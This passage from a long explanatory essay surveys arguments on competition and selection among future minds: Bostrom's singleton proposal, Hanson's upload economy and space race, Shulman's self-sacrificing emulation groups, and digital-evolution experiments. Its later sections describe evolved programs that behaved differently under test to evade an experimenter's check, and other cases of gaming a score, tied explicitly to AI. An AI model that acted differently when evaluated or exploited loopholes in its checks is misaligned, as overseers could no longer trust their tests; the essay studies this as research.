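In Bostrom's paper, eudaemonic agents could be outcompeted in two ways. They could lose their resources to fitter rivals until they died out. They could also survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth kept falling, as the slower programs' share did in the calculation with 100 programs.

Bostrom counts a shrinking share as a disaster too, because the fitter agents would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. This judgement depends on giving great weight to lives that have not begun. Someone who cared mainly about existing people might be satisfied if they and their descendants kept what they had. Bostrom's 2026 working paper on when to develop superintelligence, described in IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence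 Could Extend Human Lifespans*, concentrates instead on people who are already alive.

Eudaemonic agents might not lose in the first place. Paul Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good*, argued that natural selection favours patient agents, whatever else they value. An agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to survive and gather resources as one that wants to fill it with copies of itself. The first can compete as hard as anyone now and use the resources for its own goal later. Animals do not behave like this because they cannot plan so far ahead or pass on their values intact, but Christiano thought machines might do both.

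This is a serious challenge to premise 3, which assumes that enjoying life means growing more slowly. But the challenge works only if there is a "later". While the competition lasts, a patient agent that loves music works as hard as one that cares only about work, and if it never feels safe enough to stop, it never gets to enjoy music. A commenter on the essay added that agents able to keep their values stable might be too inefficient to survive against simpler rivals. Christiano conceded that values could change in important ways in the short term, particularly during a transition to machine intelligence. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a longer reply, disputes each premise of his argument and ends in deep uncertainty.

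### Stopping unwanted variants

Bostrom argues that if the default course is bad, people should not let the fitter agents win just because they are fitter, since a plague that killed every mammal would also count as fit. He thinks people could try to prevent non-eudaemonic agents from arising, or could change the conditions that make such agents fit.

Error-correcting codes could make random copying errors extremely rare, and an upload could check each copy against the original before running it. But uploads would also swap modules, install new abilities, learn and pick up ideas, and any of these changes might turn a eudaemonic agent into something else. Bostrom suggests a partial safeguard, a "safety pact", in which an agent authorises someone it trusts, possibly a copy of itself, to undo any change it would not have approved beforehand. To rule out every unwelcome change, a society would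 have to forbid experiment and growth altogether, and he thinks such a world would be undesirable in itself.

A simpler obstacle to prevention is that some of the unwelcome variants already exist. Some living people would upload if they could, copy themselves many times and gladly give up leisure to make more copies. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove such people from the population. He supports prevention only as a supplement, for example through laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

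### Taxes, subsidies and the rival next door

Laws and customs already change the conditions by affecting who has children and which businesses spread. Bostrom thinks a ban on outsourcing would waste its benefits, so he prefers to tax it and subsidise eudaemonic minds. Most non-eudaemonic agents could stay, and robots without feelings might even leave eudaemonic agents better off by making the economy larger. Only agents that reduced the total room for eudaemonic life would need restraining.

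Some invented figures show how this could work. Two groups are equally rich, and each earns 10 per cent a year on what it owns. The fitness-maximisers reinvest everything and grow by 10 per cent. The eudaemonic agents spend a fifth of their income on music and company, so they grow by 8 per cent. Now a government taxes the maximisers' income at a rate *t* and gives the money to the eudaemonic agents, who again spend a fifth of what they receive. The groups grow equally fast when

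1 − t = 0.8 × (1 + t)

t = 0.2 / 1.8 ≈ 0.11

A tax of about 11 per cent is enough, and both groups then grow by about 8.9 per cent a year.

The difficulty is that other governments exist. A rival country that starts equally rich, with no tax and no taste for music, grows by the full 10 per cent. It is ten times as rich after *n* years, where

(1.10 / 1.0889)ⁿ = 10

n ≈ 227

Over two centuries, the rival might well change its behaviour. But if an economy of uploads grew by 10 per cent a week instead of 10 per cent a year, the same thing would take a little over four years. This is the reasoning behind premise 5. A local power can control selection within its borders, but selection then acts between powers, and one that spends on anything except growth is at a disadvantage. Bostrom adds that a power which saw this coming might abandon its eudaemonic policy before anyone overtook it. A singleton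 would have no rivals, so it could maintain the policy indefinitely.

### Property rights and permanent alliances

One could object that eudaemonic agents do not need a government's help. If they own property and the law protects it, they can pay for their own pleasures, and a fast-growing neighbour does them no harm. *Superintelligence 18* makes a similar point about biological humans, who would do quite well if they had some investments, protected most of them from theft and trickery, and did not multiply too much. It describes the risk of failing to meet each condition as fairly small.

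Bostrom has three reasons to doubt that markets would be enough. Fitter agents might become strong enough to rob the others, openly or by getting governments to pass laws in their favour, and nobody yet owns the resources of space. Values might also drift, so that over many generations eudaemonic agents had non-eudaemonic descendants more often than the reverse. Finally, the long-term survival of eudaemonic life is a public good. A million people may want it, but each knows that a single contribution makes almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else.

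The last reason is weaker than it looks, because the free-rider problem arises only for the wish that *other* agents go on enjoying life after one's own time. An upload that loves music will buy music for itself, whatever it thinks about the distant future. The risk of theft is the most serious of the three, since the law protects owners only while somebody stronger than the thieves enforces it. The enforcer might not have to rule the world. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a list of ways to avoid a return to subsistence incomes, includes strong defensive technology as an alternative to a singleton.

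Bostrom also considers what would happen if the law broke down and agents fought over resources. The less efficient kind would not necessarily die out, as it might in a contest between two species of plant, because both kinds could belong to the same coalition. Advanced minds might be able to prove that they would never change sides by letting others scan and adjust their motives. Some eudaemonic agents could then bargain for a place in the winning coalition and be permanently safe. A permanent alliance with no rivals would itself be a kind of singleton, so Bostrom regards this as a wasteful and risky way of reaching one.

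Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that selection would favour groups of related uploads whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. He thought such groups could help solve global coordination problems but could also increase the risk of overriding human values. The economist Robin Hanson, in his response *Shulman On Superorgs*, traced the advantage partly to shared values, which make coordination easier and may take little effort to build in. Such a group would keep its promises perfectly, but its members' readiness to give up everything for it would bring their lives rather close to all work and no fun.

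### The danger of one power

The term "singleton" is broad if it includes a permanent alliance. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says that a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and effectively control major matters such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could qualify. So could a moral code that spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another and enforced it. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

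The breadth of the definition makes premise 5 easier to accept but less informative. Almost any arrangement that permanently stopped competition between top-level powers would count as a singleton, so the claim that only a singleton could do this is nearly true by definition. The argument therefore supports world government no more than it supports, say, a code of conduct that everyone upholds.

Bostrom's proposal calls for a single world authority, or singleton, that would be very hard to remove, and he acknowledges the danger. Today, a state that ruins its economy falls behind its neighbours. Its people can emigrate, or see that others live better and demand reform, and in an extreme case another state may invade. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures. With good enough surveillance and mind control, it might also prevent any challenge from within and last for ever. Bostrom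 suggests that a good singleton could guard against its own mistakes by keeping a variety of societies inside it, though a bad one presumably would not do this.

To hold off selection permanently, a singleton must be able to defeat every internal movement that would restore competition, and a tyranny could use the same ability against every movement for reform. In his 2004 paper, Bostrom acknowledges that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. He therefore treats the question of what to promote "here and now" as separate from whether a singleton is the only long-term solution.

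In 2005 Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. His main historical evidence was the growth of human organisation from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. This argument is in tension with his criticism of the Panglossians, who also extrapolated from a long trend. He adds some mechanisms, such as better lie detection or a decisive lead in AI, but notes that cryptography could work against central control.

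### Bostrom's later position

Bostrom's more recent work imagines futures in which the problem has somehow gone away. In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, he asks what would give life purpose if technology could provide almost anything instantly. Schwitzgebel objects that such a comfortable world would be unstable, because once a single lineage of self-copying AI grew exponentially, even agents with no interest in reproducing would have to compete with it for resources. Bostrom had made much the same argument twenty years earlier.

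On practical policy, Bostrom now relies on existing institutions. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) under government regulation, with shares open to investors worldwide. He argues that established property rights might prove sturdier than a scheme invented for the purpose, and that powerful shareholders would have a reason to defend those rights. He doubts that a project run by the United Nations would appeal to those who now hold power or move fast enough.

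In 2004 Bostrom had argued that property rights might not protect eudaemonic agents. The two positions are compatible, because the newer proposal concerns the arrival of AGI and the older argument concerns what selection might do over a much longer period. But the newer proposal is neutral between one leading company and several, and with several the old difficulty returns on a small scale. As he observes, a company that gives up a profitable product because it might harm society may simply leave the market to a competitor.

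## Hanson's models of copied workers and the race to settle space

Bostrom's uploads end up poor because they can copy themselves faster than the economy can grow. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, worked out the economics of this ten years before Bostrom's paper and later used similar reasoning to model the settlement of space. In both models he asks which kinds of agent would be most numerous after a long competition, setting aside what people might want the future to be like.

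### Why cheap copying lowers wages

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to finance a copy of her. She has no strong feelings about having copies, so she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. The copy starts with only a loan to repay, but it can practise law from its first day. She keeps agreeing to new copies as long as legal fees cover the loan and a tolerable life. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers, and fees fall until a copy earns only the lowest income she would accept for it.

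The other lawyers cannot prevent this by refusing to copy themselves. They lose work to her copies, and a large share of contract lawyers end up being copies of her. Her copies can enter other trades too, because investors could lend them the cost of retraining. Hanson thought janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers, since early uploads would have poor bodies or none.

How fast incomes would fall depends on the two growth rates. Suppose output doubles every 30 days and the number of copies doubles every 5. After 30 days:

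output = 2^(30/30) = 2 times its starting level

copies = 2^(30/5) = 2⁶ = 64 times their starting number

output per copy = 2 / 64 = 1/32 of its starting level

Output per copy halves every six days. If workers keep the same share of output, wages fall just as fast, until a copy earns only what its hardware costs to run. If copies at first earned 32 times that cost, their wages would fall to it within a month. After that, the number of copies could grow no faster than output.

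A doubling time of 30 days is in line with Hanson's own forecasts. He argues that factories could produce new workers as fast as they produce other equipment, and that farming and then industry each made growth much faster. In a passage reproduced by Econlib (2008), he estimates that another such change would speed up growth 60- to 250-fold, so that an economy that now doubles in 15 years would double in a week to a month. (Dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months.) Two earlier changes are weak evidence for the size of a third. But wages would fall even in a slower economy, as long as copies could multiply faster than output.

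It is less clear how far wages would fall. In *The Age of Em*, his book on the upload economy, Hanson (2016) expects nearly all wages to come within about a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware, once companies have scanned 1,000 competing people and found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. One question in a review also titled *The Age of Em* (2016) is whether wages would be 1 per cent or 50 per cent above subsistence. An upload working a 12-hour day would spend about 7 minutes earning money it did not need for survival at 1 per cent, and 4 hours at 50 per cent. At four times subsistence it would be 9 hours, which is more free income than most people in history have had.

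Even the poorest uploads would not go hungry or fall ill, and Hanson expects them to spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. They would also be unusually equal in their poverty. In a passage from his book quoted by Econlib, he explains that skill would stop earning a premium because anyone could copy a brilliant lawyer as easily as a mediocre one. He adds that the whole result depends on enough uploads being willing to copy themselves, and on uploads not having organised to avoid competing with one another.

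### Who gets copied

Hanson argues that human values would not keep wages above subsistence. Few capable people today would work for so little, but people differ, and copies of a single willing person can fill a profession. As wages fall, the population comes to consist of copies of the few who are glad to be alive even when life is hard. Investors would speed this up by looking for such people, because they are the most likely to repay their loans.

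In the long run, Hanson expects selection to favour the uploads that get the best return on everything they spend, including what they spend on leisure, rather than those that copy themselves most. Uploads that copied themselves recklessly would become numerous and then run out of money, while those reluctant to copy themselves would lose ground from the start. The winners would keep a pleasure only if it improved their work enough to cover its cost. He expects attitudes to death to change for the same reason. Some ventures would be profitable on average even though most of the copies made for them would go broke and lose their hardware. Uploads that regard that loss as no worse than forgetting a drunken party would take on such ventures and earn profits that more fearful uploads would forgo.

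In Hanson's 2016 book, copies of about 1,000 people, roughly one in eight million of those living, earn most of the wages. Hanson compares their ability with that of Olympic gold medallists and heads of state. He expects them to be conscientious, agreeable and often married and religious, because productive people today tend to be.

The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book for Econlib (2016), objected that Hanson's account is inconsistent, because employers who copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample would have no reason to choose people with romances and religious lives over humble workaholics who never complain. This seems right, and Hanson comes close to saying it himself in his 1994 essay. The objection weakens the book's portrait of upload society much more than its economics. It also brings Hanson's world closer to the one in which Bostrom's workers have nothing to enjoy. However,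 Hanson argues that brains are so complex and so poorly understood that engineers could adjust them only slightly, so he expects uploads to lose some of their inclination towards art, sex or parenthood but to keep the underlying capacities.

### Groups of copies

Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan. He expects clan members to trust one another more than siblings or even identical twins do. They would therefore borrow, bargain over wages, buy goods and take part in politics as a unit. A lender could refuse credit to a whole clan after one member deliberately defaulted. Clans would try to stop their members from competing or arguing with one another. They would also cause problems in public life, since members would favour one another, and shifting coalitions of clans might run cities and firms, with high lobbying costs. Giving each upload one vote would work badly, presumably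 because a clan could gain votes by making more copies.

Copies that Hanson calls spurs do most of the work in this economy. They are made at the start of a working day and retire or end when it is over. Using them cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but what they learn is lost. Hanson does not expect spurs to resist. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book, calls this hard to believe because each spur would be a fully aware person with its own identity. The review concedes that a spur with only enough energy and computing time for its task would have little opportunity to rebel.

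Carl Shulman's 2010 paper on groups of self-sacrificing uploads extends this practice. A group whose members do not mind deletion can save a copy of a worker at its most rested and alert, run the copy for an hour, delete it and start again from the saved state. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on short tasks. Such a group could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. When all wages are near subsistence, even a modest advantage lets the group outbid other uploads for computers, and uploads that value their individual survival can no longer afford the computers they run on.

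He does not think willing members would be hard to find. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Other members might believe that deletion is death and accept it anyway, as soldiers do. Regularly replacing working copies with the saved original would keep the group's aims from drifting.

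Shulman's most alarming example is a war between two powers. Whichever strikes first will destroy the other, but retaliation will kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. If the attackers are individuals who care about themselves, each faces a 90 per cent chance of death, which gives them a strong reason not to strike. A self-sacrificing group would regard the losses as ordinary deletions. If its copies doubled every 5 days, as in the example above, they could replace the losses in about 17 days once they had the hardware. Deterrence would fail against such a group, and states that had banned self-sacrificing groups might feel obliged to lift the ban.

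Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that sharing values has greater drawbacks than Shulman supposes. A group that keeps going back to one saved worker loses what its copies have learned, and there may be no way to merge copies that have adapted to different jobs into one mind. A single version that is good on average may be worse at every task than a specialist. He also thinks that property and contracts would provide most of the gains. An upload could agree, before making a copy, that the copy will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware, and keeping this agreement would not require devotion to a group. He points out that strong loyalty is common in small units and rare in large ones, both in nature and in human organisations.

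Hanson's argument about the size of these groups is stronger, since Shulman gives no reason why the advantages of shared values should keep growing until a group includes everybody. But contracts don't solve the problem in the war example, because they only work where someone can enforce them, and nobody can enforce a contract between two armed powers.

### People who own capital and people who do not

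Ordinary humans would earn almost nothing in this economy. In the interview *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016), Hanson explains why uploads are worse for human workers than earlier machines. Traditional machines are so unlike people that each is better at many jobs. Uploads resemble people so closely that if they are cheaper at one job, they are probably cheaper at nearly all of them, and all humans would have to retire.

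Hanson predicts that humans will get rich fast as owners even as they become marginal to the economy. For example, suppose the upload economy doubles every month and a retired human's investments double every two months. After a year the retiree is 64 times as rich, but the economy is 4,096 times as large, so the retiree's share of it has fallen to 1/64 of what it was.

A human who owned nothing would have no wage and no share of the boom. In 1994 Hanson advised people to hold a broad range of investments and, where possible, to exchange part of their future wages for shares in a fund. In 2016 he recommended assets or insurance, and warned people to prepare in advance because the change might take only five years once it began. This is reasonable advice for people with savings, but much of the world's population has little besides its labour and would depend on others choosing to share their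 wealth.

Even the owners need the uploads to go on respecting property. Hanson asks why short people do not rise up tonight and kill all the tall people, and answers that they would then have to wonder who was next, and that some of their best friends are tall. He compares humans in the upload economy to today's pensioners, whom workers rarely rob. The comparison only works if the two groups live mixed together. Hanson made this point himself in 1994, when he noted that violence is more common between separate peoples and warned against keeping uploads apart. Yet in his later account the two groups look much more like separate peoples, because uploads crowd into a few dense cities, typically think 1,000 times as fast as humans, and leave the rest of the Earth to humans. He thinks the era might last only a year or two, but at that speed uploads would go through one or two thousand years of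 politics, a long time for any system of property to survive. Caplan's short assessment, *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, argues that humans would stay in charge of business and politics as long as the copies had the psychology of robots. If he is right, humans should hope for the docile workers he accused Hanson of overlooking.

### Limiting copies and sharing the proceeds

Governments could try to keep wages up by restricting copying. Hanson doubts that this would work for long without a world government or strong agreements between states, because some country would allow copying. He argued about this by email in 2006 with James Hughes, a bioethicist who had called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hughes proposed laws to cap working hours and reserve 30 per cent of each upload's processing time for its own enrichment, and he was willing to control how many copies anyone could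 make.

Hanson answered that such rules can raise wages only a little. The further the legal wage rises above the market wage, the more an employer saves by hiring illegal copies, and the harsher the surveillance has to be. He guessed that regulation could raise wages at most tenfold, perhaps from $1 a year to $10. Enforcement might be easier, though, if only a few factories could make the hardware.

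The two men also disagreed about whether raising wages in this way would be good. Hughes held that only people who exist have rights, so nobody is wronged if a copy is never made. Hanson thought it good to create a life worth living, so he saw it as a loss that high wages would prevent vast numbers of uploads from being made. Hughes pointed out that this view leads towards what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a small and happy one. Hanson said he had never found that conclusion repugnant.

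Hanson was more open to redistribution, having suggested in 1994 that politicians tax uploads and pay the people who lose by the change. Hughes wanted to go further and supported a guaranteed basic income. Hanson found it hard to say who would count as poor. For example, each member of a clan of a million copies might earn $2 a year and need $1 to live, while a retired human receives $20,000 and needs $10,000. The human is 10,000 times as rich as each copy, but the clan as a whole has 100 times the human's income. Relative to their needs, they are equally well off. Hughes replied that he could favour a roughly equal society without first settling how to compare them. That is fair as a statement of principle, but a tax office would have to choose a measure.

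### If AI comes first

The upload economy depends on people learning to copy brains before they learn to build comparable AI. In 1994 Hanson thought this likely because designing intelligence might be one of the hardest tasks there are, whereas copying a brain requires understanding only its small parts. In his 2016 book, he assumes that when uploads arrive, other AI will be less than halfway to human ability. That order now looks wrong, because AI systems already do a great deal of skilled work and brain researchers are still far from an upload.

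The same reasoning about copying applies to machines that do not emulate brains. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson models intelligent machines in general and finds that human wages at first rise with the power of computers, because machines that do some jobs make people more valuable in the others. Once machines take over most jobs, wages can fall as fast as the price of computers. However, *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* shows that wages may stay high even when machines could do all the work, provided that people and machines are imperfect substitutes and each extra machine still makes human labour somewhat more useful. An AI that works quite differently from a person might meet these conditions, but an upload of a lawyer is too close a substitute for a human lawyer to do so.

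The abstract of Shulman's January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, also extends his argument beyond uploads to related intelligent programs of any origin. The parts of Hanson's picture that depend on the copies being people do not carry over. An AI system that a company owns does not weigh whether its copy's life would be worth living, and it receives no wage. Competition would still push the price of its work towards the cost of the hardware, but its customers and developers would decide which versions to copy.

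### The race to settle space

Hanson's second model has a much longer timescale. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), settlers spread between "oases", such as stars, using "seeds", craft that carry enough information and machinery to start a colony. Each colony grows on local resources and then builds its own seeds. Hanson assumes that nothing travels faster than light and that everyone has the same technology, which has stopped improving. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so the first seed to land keeps the oasis. He also assumes that settlers have different values, act independently and have been expanding long enough for selection to have shaped the frontier.

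A colony has to decide when to launch, how fast and how far its seeds should fly, and how heavily to shield them. If it leaves early, it can build only a few. If it waits, it can build many, but others may reach the next oasis first. Faster and longer flights gain ground and lose more seeds on the way. Hanson expresses the result as the average number of seeds from one colony that arrive at the next stop:

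G = R / (C × A)

Here R is the amount of resources the colony has for making seeds, C is the amount needed to make each seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the trip. The settlers at the very front are those with the highest average speed among all strategies for which G is at least 1. Average speed is the distance between stops divided by the total time spent growing and flying.

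In equilibrium, G is exactly 1 at the front, so each colony there sends out a great many seeds and on average just one founds a new colony. If each colony launched a million seeds and one in 100,000 survived, ten would arrive and the settlers would multiply. But one colony could launch earlier with only 100,000 seeds, still have one survivor on average, and get ahead of the rest. Its descendants would then be the front. Colonies can keep getting ahead by launching earlier until only one seed survives on average.

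This leaves nothing for any other purpose. If a lineage at the front spends a tenth of its resources on music and company and launches a tenth fewer seeds, its G is 0.9. After 100 generations, its numbers at the front fall to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1/38,000, of their original level. It can avoid this by slowing down, but then it arrives at oases that others have already used. The lineages that survive spend everything on spreading, whatever happens to the places they leave.

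Most of the settled universe would lie far behind the front. Hanson argued in 1998 that settlers who fall behind would keep the preferences that selection gave their ancestors, so they would hurry after the front instead of building anything lasting. He compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He suggests that such a wave might already have passed Earth, since it would leave behind the untouched stars and large amounts of unused matter that we see.

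The assumption about property seems the most open to challenge. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson's plainer 2008 version of the model, explains when someone could enforce property rights. While the economy around Earth is still growing quickly, later and better-equipped forces sent from there can overrun anyone who breaks the rules. Once growth slows and the fastest settlers have a long enough lead, no force limited by the speed of light can catch them. A government that wanted an orderly settlement would therefore have to be in place before the race began. It might have time, because the 1998 model also implies that settlers with the winning strategy would not leave the solar system in earnest until growth there had begun to slow. Hanson is tentative about all of this, giving at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5 per cent of humanity's descendants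 in a million years.

The 2008 version also qualifies the wildfire picture by allowing for life behind the front. A lineage can stay competitive at the front for a long time even if it occasionally leaves a few settlers at an oasis it has already used. Selection works against this only weakly, because the lineage gives up very little. Those few settlers could fill the region behind the front with life. Hanson assumes that defending a developed oasis takes far fewer resources than conquering one, so whoever stays first can stay indefinitely. What they do there would then depend on accidents of their character, which selection at the front had done little to shape.

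### Competing now and enjoying later

In 2012 Shulman argued that settlers with better aims need not lose the race. He imagines two civilisations that start near each other: the Eudaimonians, who want to fill the universe with rich and happy lives, and the Locusts, who want only to spread. The Eudaimonians can travel almost exactly as the Locusts do until they arrive at the most distant galaxies anyone can reach, and only then turn their resources to good lives. If they stopped at every star to build a good society, the Locusts would take nearly everything.

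The cost of this plan is the cost of carrying the instructions for it. A self-copying probe already needs a very large store of knowledge, and Shulman estimates that the extra instructions might add one part in a billion to it. Because engines, fuel and shielding make up most of the mass, he thinks the probe might slow down by only one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years the Eudaimonians would fall behind by

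10¹⁰ × 10⁻¹² = 0.01 light-years

which is far less than the distance between neighbouring stars. Nobody has built such a probe, so the trillionth is a guess, but it could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. With a penalty of one part in a million they would be 10,000 light-years behind, which is less than the width of our galaxy. A penalty of 1 per cent would put them 100 million light-years behind, and that would cost them a great deal.

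If space were infinite, any speed penalty, however small, would eventually let the Locusts surround their rivals. A settler slower by one part in a trillion would be a trillion light-years behind after a trillion trillion light-years, and would have been surrounded long before then. Shulman replies that the race has an end, because the universe is expanding and only galaxies within some billions of light-years are reachable. As the last of these fill up, settlers also have less reason to burn a whole star system for a slight gain in speed. A settler at the last reachable galaxy has nobody left to race, so patient agents get the "later" that was missing from Christiano's argument.

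Shulman and Hanson mainly disagree about whether a settler's final aim can survive the race unchanged. In Hanson's 1998 model, values vary or mutate, selection at the front favors those that make people hurry, and their descendants keep hurrying after speed has stopped being useful. Shulman assumes that a lineage can store its aim in a file, protect the file with redundant copies and error-correcting codes, and obey it billions of years later. As with Bostrom's uploads, these protections would prevent accidental changes but might not stop intelligent descendants from reinterpreting their instructions or deliberately rewriting them.

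The number of generations affects how likely that is. With stops every 10 light-years, a journey of 10 billion light-years takes a billion generations, and an aim with even a tiny chance of changing at each stop would probably not last. With stops every million light-years, the journey takes only 10,000 generations. *Space races*, a paper on the fastest ways to settle the universe, makes this point against Hanson's model. His settlers make short hops, which gives selection many generations to act. Long hops would give it few, and competition might lead to different strategies. Hanson explicitly assumes that no seed can reliably make a rapid trip of a million light-years. If that is wrong, the first settlers' values could matter more than how selection changes them on the way.

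## Digital organisms: what happened when programs were left to evolve

Nobody can yet test how competition would change uploads or interstellar settlers, but researchers have watched selection act on much simpler software for more than thirty years. In these experiments, short computer programs called digital organisms copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for memory and processor time.

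### Memory as territory, processor time as food

The biologist Thomas Ray doubted that ordinary machine code could evolve much, because almost any random change breaks it, so he invented a computer language that tolerates errors. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, the resulting simulated computer, which has only 32 instructions. A Tierran program jumps to the nearest pattern in memory that complements one of its own, so a mutation may send it to different code instead of crashing it.

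Memory is the territory in this world, with room for 60,000 instructions. Each program has its own block, which other programs can read and even run but cannot overwrite. Processor time serves as food, and the system gives each program a small slice in turn. When memory is about 80 per cent full, a routine that Ray called the reaper starts removing programs, generally the oldest first, but programs whose instructions fail move up the queue.

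Ray began each run with a single program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, which could only copy itself. It found the patterns marking its beginning and end, subtracted one position from the other to get its length, and reserved a new block of that size. Its copying routine then filled the block one instruction at a time, and the copy became an independent program. Copying flipped roughly one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so copying errors altered about one offspring in 12 to 31. Other errors came from random changes to memory and from instructions that occasionally misfired.

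### Parasites and the defences against them

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. A single flipped bit could produce one by turning the pattern that marks the ancestor's copying routine into the pattern that marks the end of the program. The program then measured its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and copied only those 45. Without a copying routine, the offspring could not reproduce alone, but it could run the routine of any ancestor nearby. It reproduced faster because it had less to copy, and it harmed its host directly only by competing for space. When parasites became too common, many of them had no host within reach, their instructions failed and the reaper removed them. The hosts then recovered, and the two populations rose and fell like those of predators and prey.

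Later, hosts of 79 instructions evolved resistance to the original type of parasite, and a parasite of 51 instructions evolved that could exploit them. Another host, again of 80 instructions, evolved a copying routine that captured the processor of any parasite that ran it. Instead of returning control, the routine replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with those of the host, so the parasite's processor made copies of the host from then on. Ray called such programs hyper-parasites, and they drove the parasites extinct.

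That left a population of close relatives. Among them evolved programs of 61 instructions that could reproduce only next to others like themselves, because each relied on its neighbour to pass control back to it. Cheaters of 27 instructions then appeared between these neighbours and captured control as it passed.

Nobody wrote parasitism into Tierra, and none of these programs had any representation of a goal. The parasite spread because short programs copy quickly and because the rules let programs run one another's code. Its presence also allowed more sizes of program to survive. Ray switched off mutation and put 20 sizes of host together, and after 30 million instructions only the eight smallest remained. When he added the 45-instruction parasite, 16 sizes, including the parasite, remained after 35 million instructions.

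Selection can also favour programs that do not destroy their neighbours. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), self-copying programs converged on such strategies even when cooperating took several steps of computation and programs had to solve tasks together to get energy.

Tierra's programs evolved inside a simulated computer. Ray chose this design partly because programs that evolved in the code of real machines might turn into viruses that were hard to eradicate. Tierra's programs were only data on the real computer, and he thought them no more dangerous than a word processor's text file. Tierra therefore shows how readily exploitation evolves, but not whether people could contain such programs outside a simulation.

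### Avida and the evolution of a complex function

In Tierra, programs gained an advantage mainly by copying themselves faster and exploiting one another. Avida, a later system, also lets experimenters reward programs for performing particular tasks. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* to ask whether random mutation and selection could build a function that needs many parts.

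Each population had 3,600 organisms, which started as identical copies of a 50-instruction ancestor that could only copy itself. An organism could speed up its own processing by performing any of nine logical operations on 32-bit strings. The two easiest doubled its speed. The hardest, EQU, finds the positions where two strings agree, and it multiplied speed by 32. The rewards multiplied one another, so an organism that performed EQU and one of the easiest operations ran 2 × 32 = 64 times as fast as one that performed neither. Only one of Avida's 26 instructions is a logical operation, and EQU requires at least five coordinated uses of it.

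EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When the experimenters rewarded EQU but none of the simpler operations, it evolved in none of 50, even though those populations produced more variants. No single simpler operation was essential, and EQU still evolved in about a third of populations when one or two of the simpler operations went unrewarded.

The experimenters could also trace the complete ancestry of a successful organism, which biologists can rarely do. In the population they studied most closely, EQU appeared at the 111th mutational step from the ancestor. The step before it had destroyed a simpler operation and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. When the experimenters reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. The mutation was therefore necessary for EQU, although anyone judging variants only by their immediate performance would have discarded the one that carried it.

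The experiment gave a clear answer to the question about complexity, but under favourable conditions, because the experimenters had provided a series of rewards leading towards EQU. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* notes the criticism that Avida's organisms do not interact directly and that its designers added outside tasks to stop evolution from stagnating.

### Organisms that behaved differently when tested

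*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes, includes an account from Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers. Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

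The test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Organisms had evolved that stopped copying when they received those numbers and copied quickly at other times. Ofria then made the test inputs as random as those in the normal environment. This helped, but organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. One that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test. If it passed, its exact copies would not be tested, because the system tested only new mutants. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each lineage and deleting any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

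The organisms passed Ofria's test without knowing anything about him or his purpose, so they were not deceiving him. The test removed every organism that copied itself quickly while being tested. The only fast copiers that could survive were those that happened to be slow during the test, and these multiplied. Any test that decides which variants survive will favour variants that pass it for the wrong reasons, if such variants arise, which is why some writers now treat the case as a warning about AI. Ofria lost control for a time over what was copied, though he could have switched the experiment off at any moment.

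Many of the other anecdotes have the same structure. The computer artist Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for their average speed, hoping they would evolve to walk. Instead, they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. In another project, researchers used evolution to repair a faulty sorting program and tested whether the numbers in its output were in order. One evolved version always returned an empty list, which passed the test because it contained nothing out of order. In another experiment, a program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring system then gave perfect marks to it and all its rivals.

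These stories do not show how often evolution exploits a test. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising cases and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, which left out experiments that went as planned. They do think the most common surprise in the field is probably that researchers select for something other than what they intended. In most of the cases they describe, the researchers found the loophole and closed it. But they often noticed it only because the result was absurd, such as a creature that was supposed to walk but could not. A loophole that produced a plausible result would be harder to notice.

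### Self-copying programs from random code

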